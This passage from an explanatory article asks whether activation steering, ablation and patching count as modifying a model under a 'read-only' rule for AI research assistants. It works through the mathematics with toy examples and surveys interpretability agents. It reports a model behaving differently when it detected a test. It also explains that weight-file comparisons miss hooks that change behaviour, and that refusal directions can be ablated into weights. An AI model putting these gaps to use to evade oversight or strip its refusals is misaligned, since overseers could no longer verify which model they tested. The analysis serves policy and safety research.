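# Read-only access rules and interpretability experiments: do activation steering, ablation and patching modify a model's weights?

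## What weights and activations are, and what a read-only rule is meant to prevent

A read-only rule lets a researcher or an AI assistant inspect and run an AI model but not change it. The term comes from computing, where a user can open a read-only file but cannot save over it. For an AI model, the obvious thing to protect is its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training and which determine how it responds to any input.

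A read-only rule becomes unclear in interpretability research, where researchers look inside models to find out how they produce their answers. Many interpretability experiments interfere with a model while it runs. This changes the model's answers, sometimes greatly, without changing its weights. Whether such an experiment breaks the rule depends on what counts as changing a model.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

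Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights in small steps over a very large amount of text. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that interpretability researchers often study, has about eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill a file of roughly 16 gigabytes. Downloading or stealing a model means copying this file.

To use the model, a program copies the weights from the file into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Changing the copy in memory does not change the file, and the change is lost when the program stops unless someone saves it. If someone replaces the file, a running program keeps using the weights in memory until it next loads the file.

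The model turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Each run through this chain is called a forward pass. A language model produces one word or fragment of a word per pass, so a long answer takes hundreds of passes. The intermediate results are called activations. They depend on both the weights and the input, so a new sentence produces new activations even though the weights stay the same.

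Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that share a common channel, the residual stream: a running list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

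h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attn is the attention part of the layer, which carries information from one text position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and in its classic form computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The W's and b's are weights. The h's, and everything the model computes from them, are activations. Each layer adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all layers so far. An experimenter can therefore subtract one layer's contribution or add a new one.

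Training needs a further step. After a forward pass, the training program scores the error in the output with a number called the loss, L, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that number, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

θ stands for all the weights together, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary use of a finished model, or inference, consists of forward passes alone. However many questions people ask it, the weights do not move.

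### Four ways to interfere with a model

A toy model with three weights can show the main kinds of experiment. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes a single activation a = 2x₁ − x₂, and outputs 3a. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3. The input (4, 1) gives an activation of 7 and an output of 21, and the input (1, 1) gives an activation of 1 and an output of 3.

Activation steering adds a chosen quantity to an activation to push the model's behaviour in one direction. Adding 5 to a on the input (4, 1) raises the output from 21 to 36. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Setting a to zero makes the output zero. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Running the model on (4, 1) with the activation saved from (1, 1) lowers the output to 3, which indicates that the difference between the two outputs passes through a. A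 weight edit changes one of the learned numbers. Changing the 2 to a 3 raises the output for (4, 1) to 33 and also changes the output for every other input in which x₁ is not zero.

Steering, ablation and patching, together called inference-time interventions, do not change the 2, the −1 or the 3. In a real model, researchers carry them out with hooks, which are pieces of code that attach to a layer and read or change its activations as the model runs.

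In a full-size model, the steering quantity is a long list of numbers called a steering vector. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher picks a concept, finds the corresponding direction in the activations (for instance by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love"), and adds that vector at certain layers while the model writes. Safety testers already use the method. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, which made its test results hard to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and could then observe how the model behaved without it.

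Ostermann and colleagues compare steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights. Prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. They rate steering as easy to reverse and note that it does not update the weights, but they also argue that it is a way of adapting a model, like fine-tuning, and more than a laboratory technique. Both points seem right, and together they are a problem for a rule that mentions only weights, because steering can give people a model that behaves differently without changing the weights.

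### Why anyone would want the rule

The background to read-only rules is a worry about AI systems that improve AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check the results. In 2026 two members of the US Congress, George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, introduced a bill under which a federal centre would monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Whitesides warned that when people "let machines train machines, small glitches can snowball into major security risks" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Other proposals go further than monitoring. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026), and *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the site If Anyone Builds It would restrict research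 into better ways of making the most advanced models.

A ban that broad could also stop AI assistants from doing research that makes models safer. One way to allow this research is to exempt safety work in which the assistant cannot change a model's weights. This condition is appealing partly because it looks checkable, since ordinary computer systems have controlled permission to write to files for decades. By contrast, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found no existing method for demonstrating that a training process is not improving itself past some threshold.

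The read-only rule is meant to prevent an assistant from producing a more capable successor, people from mistaking an altered model for the one that was examined, and lasting changes from going unnoticed.

An assistant that can write to weights can train models, and those models may be better than it is, including at training models. Removing write access stops the assistant from training such models itself, but it could still discover something that helps a person or another system build one.

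Mistaking one model for another matters because safety findings apply to a particular set of weights. If evaluators test a model on Monday and an assistant fine-tunes it on Tuesday, the test report no longer describes the model in use. Barez and colleagues therefore advise regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model in question. If nobody could write to the weights during a study, they are the same at the end as at the start. Even so, a hook that someone forgets to remove can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

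An unnoticed change is a different danger, because it can do harm long after the study ends. A small adjustment to a model's billions of weights may alter its responses only in rare circumstances, and nobody can spot it by reading the numbers. An assistant could introduce one through a bug as easily as on purpose. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that whoever proposes a lasting update should not also be able to approve it, and that each accepted update should carry a record of its source, the evidence for it and who verified it. A read-only rule is stricter, since the assistant cannot make the update at all.

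As of December 2026, no law, treaty draft or laboratory policy appears to contain a read-only clause for AI assistants in those words. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes styles of access to a model, including sampling its outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it, which is close to the distinction a read-only rule needs. However, it considers access for company teams, governments, auditors, researchers and the public, not for AI assistants. Barez and colleagues propose five layers of safeguards for automated interpretability, including expert checks on random samples and tests with deliberately misleading inputs. All five concern whether the explanations are right, and none limits what the automated system may write to. Stan's account of the Khanna bill mentions no exemption for safety research. For now, the read-only condition is an idea for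 how someone might draft an exemption.

A read-only rule would block a good deal of automated safety research, because that research consists of training models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, had proposed fixes for alignment failures (cases where a model behaves against its developers' intentions) in an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours the automated work had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning fix was a set of just over 2,000 training examples, which has no effect until someone uses it to change a model's weights. In an earlier experiment, agents looked for better ways to train a small model with an even weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic found that they recovered 97% of the available improvement, while two of its human researchers had recovered 23% after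 a week. The agents' work cost $18,000, including the cost of training models. A read-only assistant could have drafted ideas for either project but could not have tested them.

### AI agents that run interpretability experiments

Interpretability is the safety research that such an exemption would most plausibly leave open, and AI agents already do it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, MAIA, which connected GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, to programming tools and was asked to explain single neurons in image-recognition models. MAIA looked at the images that activated a neuron most strongly, guessed what the neuron detected, then tested the guess by generating or editing pictures, such as adding antelope horns to a horse. In a test on artificial neurons with known functions, human judges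 preferred its descriptions to those of an older automatic method in 73% of comparisons, and to those of human experts in 53%. It still needed supervision because it tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to generalise from a few images.

MAIA altered only the pictures that went into the models, so its experiments would satisfy almost any read-only rule, but its findings still led to a better model. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by the background of the photograph. MAIA picked out 22 neurons that it judged to respond to the dogs themselves, and the researchers then trained a new final stage on those neurons alone. Accuracy on images with changed backgrounds rose from 73.1% to 83.7%, compared with 75.7% when a standard statistical method chose 22 neurons from the same data. A read-only rule for assistants would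 have permitted every step, because people did the training.

More recent agents intervene inside the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 study circuits, groups of components that together perform one task, in language models as large as LLaMA-7B. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to tell them apart, read the results and tried again. It could trace which tokens an attention component attended to, translate intermediate activations into words, look up token positions, and patch activations from one prompt into another. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis.

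On six tasks that human researchers had already analysed, the agent's explanations were competitive with theirs but did not consistently match them. The agent also did no better than the same model working in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. Some of the agreement may come from memory, as Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task. But the agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with the earlier research. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

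The agent named a tool and supplied the arguments, and a separate program carried out the request. None of the tools could change the weights. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave their agent more freedom by letting it write and run its own Python code as well as use ready-made functions for ablation and patching. On 84 small transformers with known circuits, the best underlying model labelled 79% of components correctly, and another identified the overall task in 83% of cases. In an arithmetic circuit inside Llama-3-8B, the agent explained eight of ten components correctly when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It struggled to test its own ideas because of incomplete plans and code that failed to run.

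Agents can also steer models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on finding meaningful patterns in a model's activations and then using those patterns to change the model's behaviour. Different agents did best on different measures.

For a read-only rule, the agent's freedom to write code matters more than its score. In Python, changing a weight in memory takes about as little code as changing an activation, so an agent that can do the second can do the first unless the surrounding system blocks it. To sort out what such an agent may do, it helps to ask where a change happens and how long it lasts. The change can be in the input, the activations, the copy of the weights in memory, or the weight file. It can last for a single forward pass, for the life of a running program, or for as long as anyone keeps the file.

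## Activation steering and the weight change that does the same thing

Activation steering is the simplest case for asking where a change happens, because a researcher can make the same change in two places. They can use a hook to add a vector to the activations, which leaves the weights alone, or they can edit a small number of weights. Under the right conditions, the two versions of the model give identical outputs for every input, but only the first would pass a check that the weights are unchanged.

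### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, which they called Activation Addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The method needs only those two short prompts. A program runs the model on each, padding the shorter prompt so that the two recordings line up, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. It then subtracts the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording to get the steering vector. On later text, the program multiplies the vector by a number that sets the strength and adds it at the same layer, and the forward pass continues from there. The model completed "I hate you because" with an insult when it was not steered, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

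Turner and colleagues tested which layer to steer in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each text position. They made a vector for weddings and added it at a different layer in each test. It had an effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and was less effective at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% of the unsteered ones.

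A vector from one pair of prompts also picks up differences that have nothing to do with the intended concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang, and the two answers were yes and no. The program records the activations at the answer letter, which is the only place where the prompts differ, and averages the differences over all N pairs:

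v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Suppose each activation vector had two numbers and there were two pairs. If the first pair were (1.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 1.0), the difference would be (0.7, −0.8). If the second were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 1.3), the difference would be (0.3, −1.2). The steering vector would be the average of the two differences, (0.5, −1).

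To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn of two Llama 2 chat models and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the model with 7 billion weights, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the model with 13 billion.

The effect also depends on the behaviour. In the larger model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, in which the model accepts correction from its developers, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy score was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

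Stronger steering eventually damages the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. As they raised the strength, the model's preference for the target concept grew steadily at first and then levelled off. Its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer was highest with almost no steering and fell as they steered harder in either direction. They suggest that a large push moves the activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle. Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 2025 revision of their paper, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (2023). On one set of toxic forum posts, steering lowered the toxicity score only from 0.323 to 0.305, while a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

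The remaining choice is where in the text to add the vector. Turner and colleagues added it at the beginning of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added it only after the prompt, at every position, so that it acted on each word as the model wrote its answer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every position, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last position of the prompt.

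All of these methods make a vector using only forward passes. Panickssery and colleagues made one in less than five minutes on one GPU, whereas fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. An AI assistant that can run a model and attach hooks but cannot train one could therefore carry out the entire procedure.

### The same change as a new bias

The last step in many parts of a transformer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. W and b are both weights. Steering the output of this step with vector v at strength a gives:

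Wz + b + av

Neither a nor v depends on the input, so someone can add av to the bias in advance:

Wz + b + av = Wz + b′, where b′ = b + av

The steering vector (0.5, −1) from the earlier example shows this. Suppose the strength a is 2, the bias b is (0, 0), the input z is (1, 1), and W is the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 2]], which keeps the first number and doubles the second. Without steering, the output is (1, 2). A hook that adds 2 × (0.5, −1) = (1, −2) changes the output to (2, 0). Changing the bias to (1, −2) and using no hook also gives (2, 0). Both methods give (4, 0) for the input (3, 1), and their outputs match for every other input, so the bias change is an equivalent weight edit.

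The edit can also go into the step that reads the activations. Adding av to the input z changes the output to W(z + av) + b, which equals Wz + (b + aWv). With the same numbers, both expressions equal (2, −2). The beginner tutorial *Implementing activation steering* includes code for this version. The code saves the original bias, replaces it, generates text and then restores the original.

Turner and colleagues described steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". Xu and colleagues build a general framework on this connection, in which ordinary fine-tuning changes both W and b, LoRA changes W through two small matrices, and steering changes only b. When they trained all three kinds of change on the same tasks, the preference and coherence curves had much the same shape.

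The new bias is tiny compared with the model. In Llama-3-8B, a steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream, while the model has eight billion weights.

Some released models have steering written into their weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a method for making a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Each head's shift is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength and by how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. A model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes a version of Llama 2 7B with the intervention "baked" in, and the card for *honest_llama_7B*, also on Hugging Face, lists a strength of 15 on 48 heads. People who download these models get the steered behaviour without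 installing a hook.

### When the two routes differ

The identity holds only if the same vector is added at every position and on every input. The model must also have a bias in the right place, and some models do not.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of weight matrices but not of biases, so the identity still holds. If a new matrix W′ satisfied W′z = Wz + av for every z, then setting z to zero would make both matrix products zero and leave av = 0, which means no steering. A bias can hold the offset because it does not multiply the input. However, the parameters that Glass and colleagues list as places to write an edit are all matrices, and three of their five models belong to the Llama family, whose attention and MLP layers have no biases.

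Writing steering into a Llama model therefore requires adding a new bias. This is a small job, but the program that loads the model must be set up to handle the extra numbers. The example code on the first Hugging Face card turns on an option to run custom model code, probably for this reason. Adding a bias leaves all the original weights as they were, so a read-only rule against changing existing weights would allow it, while a rule against any change to the model's parameters would not.

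Many researchers steer the residual stream, which is a running sum with no matrix or bias of its own. According to the tutorial, the bias method generally does not work there. But you can still add a constant vector through the component that last wrote to the stream. A layer outputs h′ + MLP(h′), so adding av to the MLP's final bias adds av to the whole sum.

That solution fails in models that normalise the output of a component before adding it to the stream, as Google's Gemma 2 does. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, by an amount that depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, dividing the unsteered output (1, 2) by its root mean square gives about (0.63, 1.26), and steering after that step gives (1.63, −0.74). If the steering is in the bias, the normalisation acts on (2, 0) and gives (1.41, 0). Matching the steering exactly would require a new bias after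 the normalisation.

Steering at selected positions causes a different problem, because a bias acts at every position. Writing Panickssery and colleagues' vectors into the bias would affect the user's prompt as well as the model's answer. A program could match the steered output exactly by using the original bias for the prompt and switching to b′ when the model began to write, but this would change the weights in memory partway through each conversation. No single, permanent change to the bias can match a vector added at only one position, as in *Steering Awareness*.

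A new bias can't reproduce conditional steering either. Suppose a hook adds (1, −2) only when the first number in the output is greater than 2. The input (1, 1) gives (1, 2), which the hook leaves unchanged, and the input (3, 1) gives (3, 2), which the hook changes to (4, 0). A new bias would shift both outputs. Reproducing the condition would require an extra component to test for it, such as a new neuron, which would change the model's architecture as well as its parameters.

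### Folding more steering into the weights

Even so, some steering that varies with the input does fit into existing layers. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, a paper from October 2026, showed how to do this for one family of methods. They start with a probe, a small classifier that reads an activation x and scores how strongly a concept is present. The usual probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The direction that raises its score fastest is always the same, which leads to a constant steering vector. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic probe instead:

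f(x) = xᵀQx + w·x + c

Q is a symmetric matrix, w a vector and c a number, and all three come from training the probe on examples with and without the concept. The direction that raises this score fastest is 2Qx + w, which changes with x. Steering along it at strength α gives:

x + α(2Qx + w) = (I + 2αQ)x + αw

The steered activation is (I + 2αQ)x + αw, where I is the identity matrix. This is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. If x is the output of a layer, so that x = Wz + b, then changing the layer's weight matrix to (I + 2αQ)W and its bias to (I + 2αQ)b + αw has the same effect as steering.

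With the same W as before, α = 1, Q = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] and w = (0, −1), the rule doubles the first number of x and subtracts 1 from the second. For the input (1, 1), it changes x from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and for (3, 1), it changes x from (3, 2) to (6, 1). The shifts are (1, −1) and (3, −1), so no constant vector could produce both. A layer with the new matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and the new bias (0, −1) gives the steered result for both inputs.

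Zhu and Khalili also proved that steering along the slope of a smooth score can be folded into a layer in this way only when the score is quadratic or simpler. With a more complicated score, the program has to recompute the direction for every word. This limit applies to steering that follows a score, and a layer can also absorb any other intervention that consists of a fixed matrix and a fixed vector, whether or not it came from a probe.

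In tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a judge model rated 41.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers as true with quadratic steering, 39.5% with a vector made from the difference of averages, and 38.1% with an ordinary probe. On Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 42.2%, 37.2% and 36.7% respectively. To find out why quadratic steering did better, Zhu and Khalili kept the same probe on the Llama model but replaced the varying direction with its average. The score fell to 38.6%, so the improvement came from adapting to each input. The results on resisting attempts to get round a model's safety training were more mixed. One type of attack succeeded in 9% of cases against quadratic steering and 0% against a rival method called Spherical Steering, which did worse on maths problems.

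The main limit of WAQS is again the residual stream. The matrix I + 2αQ has to multiply the whole stream, including the part that bypasses the layer, and that path has no weight matrix to edit. The constant part αw could still go into a bias, but Llama models lack biases, so they would need a new parameter to hold it.

### Turning weight changes into steering

A steering vector can only approximate a change to a weight matrix, because the matrix change shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, while a single steering vector is the same for every input.

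*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely more flexible steering can imitate fine-tuning. When the changes are small, the two methods have nearly the same mathematical form, although steering an MLP's input cannot reproduce changes to its final matrix. Adila and colleagues therefore steered after the MLP's output had joined the residual stream, and they trained their interventions to respond to the current activations. Across their tasks and models, average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. Steering at this point still changes the MLP's output and the rest of the stream together, whereas fine-tuning the MLP can change only what it adds. Using steering and fine-tuning at once beat either method alone by up to 3.8%.

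A second paper from October 2026 tackles the harder problem of compressing a weight change into constant vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, begin by training a LoRA adapter for a behaviour and attaching a dial s to it, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 applies the adapter in full. They then calculate how fast the activations at a chosen layer move as the dial begins to turn:

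h(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h/∂s, with the slope ∂h/∂s measured at s = 0

This slope is a list of numbers with the same length as the activations. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts and use the average as the steering vector. The method has two sources of error, since the activations may not move in a straight line as the dial turns and the average may fit a particular prompt poorly. Kunda and colleagues proved upper limits on both errors and developed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that is meant to keep the errors small.

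They tested the method on three small models and three styles of writing: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, overly sophisticated language. A classifier judged whether each answer showed the intended style or combination of styles. The new vectors succeeded in 46.4% of cases on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method and 27.4% for Panickssery and colleagues' method. When Kunda and colleagues left the adapters in the weights, the success rate was 79.9%. The gap between steering and the adapters was widest for analogies, where steering succeeded in 19.8% of cases and the adapters in 74.8%. Some of the gap arose because steering acted on one layer and the adapters on all of them, so 46.4% is not the most that steering could achieve.

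Making these vectors requires training, which an assistant without write access could not do unless the rule let it train adapters. But if someone else had already made a vector, the assistant could load it with a hook, which would reproduce part of the effect of training.

### Does steering change the model?

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of steering but disagree about how to describe it. Much of the steering literature treats unchanged weights as the method's distinguishing feature. Turner and colleagues sort earlier work by whether it intervenes on weights or activations, and they place their own method in the second group. The original code for Panickssery and colleagues' method replaces layers of the loaded model with modified versions. The documentation for steering_vectors, a programming library, calls this a change to the model's architecture, which the library avoids by using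 hooks.

Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, whether the change is in the weights, the activations or the prompt. They count steering because the weights determine which behaviours are possible, while the activations determine which ones occur. The bias identity supports their view and weakens the idea that steering is a fundamentally different kind of intervention, because in some cases steering and a weight edit produce models that give the same answers to every input. The two methods still differ in how easily people can undo them and whether they leave a trace in the weight file.

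Under a read-only rule that follows the first view, an assistant may steer at any strength, and inspectors can check compliance by comparing the weights before and after the work. The rule forbids b′ but allows the hook that does the same thing. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to prevent unnoticed lasting changes, because a hook disappears when the program stops unless someone saves the vector and loads it again. It makes much less sense if the aim is to stop people from mistaking an altered model for the one evaluators tested, because the steered model differs from the tested one exactly as much as the edited model does.

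A rule based on Ostermann and colleagues' definition would cover steering, but it would also cover prompting, and an assistant that could not prompt a model could hardly study it. The rule would need a narrower test. A rule that allowed every reversible change would let an assistant train LoRA adapters, which Ostermann and colleagues rate as easy to reverse, along with prompts and steering. They rate only full fine-tuning and training on human feedback as hard to reverse. Reversibility also depends on record-keeping, since anyone with a copy of the original bias can quickly undo b′.

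Ostermann and colleagues warn that, because people can switch steering on and off while a model runs, it can be hard to establish afterwards who or what was responsible for the model's behaviour. This warning applies under either view. A rule could address the problem by allowing steering only if the assistant logs the vector, layer, strength and positions for every run, so that reviewers could reproduce any steered answer. For a constant vector added at every position, the log would also contain everything someone with write access needs to calculate b′ and make the change permanent.

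## Ablation and patching: which can be written into the weights and which cannot

Like steering, ablation can be written into a layer's weights only if it amounts to multiplying the layer's output by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. Several kinds of ablation meet this condition, so anyone with write access can make them permanent. Patching does not, because the inserted values come from another run and change whenever that run changes.

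### Four kinds of ablation

Take one component of a model, such as an attention head, and let y be the list of numbers it outputs at one position in a text. To ablate the component, a researcher overwrites y as the model runs. The common replacements are:

Zero ablation: y becomes 0.

Mean ablation: y becomes m, the average of y over a set of reference texts.

Resample ablation: y becomes ỹ, the component's output on some other text, usually one that a program picks at random.

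Directional ablation: y becomes y − r(rᵀy), where r is a direction, written as a vector whose squared entries add up to 1.

Directional ablation removes only the part of the output y that lies along r. Multiplying r and y entry by entry and adding the results gives rᵀy, which measures how far y points along r. Ablation then subtracts rᵀy times r from y. If y is (3, 3) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then rᵀy is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2, and the output becomes (3, 3) − 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, −0.36).

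Replacing a component's output with zero can disrupt the later layers, because training adjusts them to the component's usual output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, gives a similar warning and suggests zero ablation only when the researcher has no second text to compare with.

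Mean and resample ablation keep the activations closer to their normal range. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant. Suppose a head outputs a person's name. Its average over many sentences no longer identifies the person, but it still carries the signal that a name comes next. The choice of reference texts therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues were studying sentences in which one name appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the signal that a name had been repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

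The two methods can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the rest of the model once, while resampling runs the model many times and averages the effects. If a component outputs 1 on half of the texts and 3 on the other half, and a later layer squares that number, mean ablation gives 2² = 4. Resampling gives 1 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 5.

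### Zero and mean ablation in the weights

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Each head computes its output as y = Wz, where z is a list of numbers and W is the head's own output matrix. Setting every entry of W to zero makes y zero for every z, which matches zero ablation of that head at every position and on every input. Model files usually store the output matrices of a layer's heads side by side as one large matrix, so the edit zeroes a block of columns. The head's other matrices can stay as they are, because nothing they compute reaches the rest of the model. Zeroing a single neuron's column in an MLP's final matrix ablates that neuron in the same way.

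For mean ablation, the editor also adds the average m to the layer's bias after setting W to zero, so the head contributes m whatever the input. Llama models have no bias there, so the editor has to create one, as with steering.

Changing a bias can reproduce mean ablation when the experiment uses one average everywhere, but many experiments use several. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate average for each text position within each sentence template, because the position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another. A bias is the same for every sentence, so it cannot switch between those averages.

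Ablating a component does not always remove the behaviour that depends on it. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified three heads that copy the right name into the answer. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name. *The Hydra Effect* found this kind of compensation more widely, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put it at about 70% of the lost effect.

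If someone wrote such an ablation into the weights, comparing the files would reveal the edit, yet the model would probably complete the sentences almost as well as before. Steering can change the behaviour a great deal while the files stay identical. Comparing files is therefore a good way to detect edits to a model, but not changes in its behaviour.

### Removing a direction from the whole model

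The edit for directional ablation of a single component follows from multiplying out the formula. If y = Wz, then:

y − r(rᵀy) = Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − r(rᵀW))z

The new matrix is W′ = W − r(rᵀW). Take r = (0.6, 0.8) again, with W = [[1, 2], [3, 0]] and z = (1, 1). The original output Wz is (3, 3), and a hook that removes r turns it into (0.48, −0.36), as before. For the weight edit:

rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0) = (3, 1.2)

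r(rᵀW) = [[1.8, 0.72], [2.4, 0.96]]

W′ = [[−0.8, 1.28], [0.6, −0.96]]

Multiplying W′ by (1, 1) also gives (0.48, −0.36). With a different input, z = (2, 0), both routes give (−1.6, 1.2). Zhu and Khalili describe this kind of edit as input-independent, and the matrix is the same for every input. But the edit removes 4.2 units of r for the first input and 6 for the second.

Researchers usually want to remove a direction from the residual stream as a whole, so that no later layer can use it. They do this with a hook that removes r after every addition to the stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proved that this too has an equivalent weight edit. Let x be the stream just before a component adds its output Wz. Removing r from the sum gives:

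x + Wz − r(rᵀ(x + Wz)) = x − r(rᵀx) + (W − r(rᵀW))z

If the hook has already removed r after every earlier addition, x has no component along r, so rᵀx is zero. The right-hand side then becomes x + W′z, which is what the model computes with W′ in place of W and no hook.

The argument starts with the embedding matrix, which turns each word or fragment into its first list of numbers. Editing this matrix in the same way makes the stream begin without r. Each later edit keeps r out, so the hooked model and the edited model have the same stream at every layer. Arditi and colleagues list everything that must be edited: the embedding matrix, the matrix that encodes text position (in models that have one), the output matrix of every attention layer and MLP, and any biases added to those outputs. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and no position matrix, so the edit covers 65 matrices.

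This avoids the problem that limited WAQS, where the steering matrix had to multiply the whole stream, including the part that bypasses the layer. Directional ablation also acts on the whole stream, but removing r a second time changes nothing, so it is enough for each component to remove r once from its own output. Other operations do not have this property. Vu and Nguyen (2025) object in *Angular Steering* that directional ablation leaves no room for partial suppression. A researcher could instead use a hook that halves the part along r, but a hook that acts after every addition to the stream would halve the early layers' contributions repeatedly. Halving the part along r in each matrix would halve each contribution only once, so the two models would differ.

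When its conditions are met, the equivalence is exact, even if the ablation changes the model's behaviour a lot. But the link that Adila and colleagues found between fine-tuning and steering may not hold when the changes are large.

Directional ablation is also harder to undo than steering once it is written into the weights. Anyone who knows the steering vector and its strength can subtract the scaled vector from the new bias to recover the old one. Knowing r is not enough to recover W from W′, because the edit has erased the part of W that wrote along r. Recovery also requires a saved copy of the original matrix, or at least of rᵀW, for each of the 65 matrices. A rule that allowed reversible weight changes would have to specify whether a change counts as reversible if undoing it depends on a saved copy.

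### Where the equivalence breaks down

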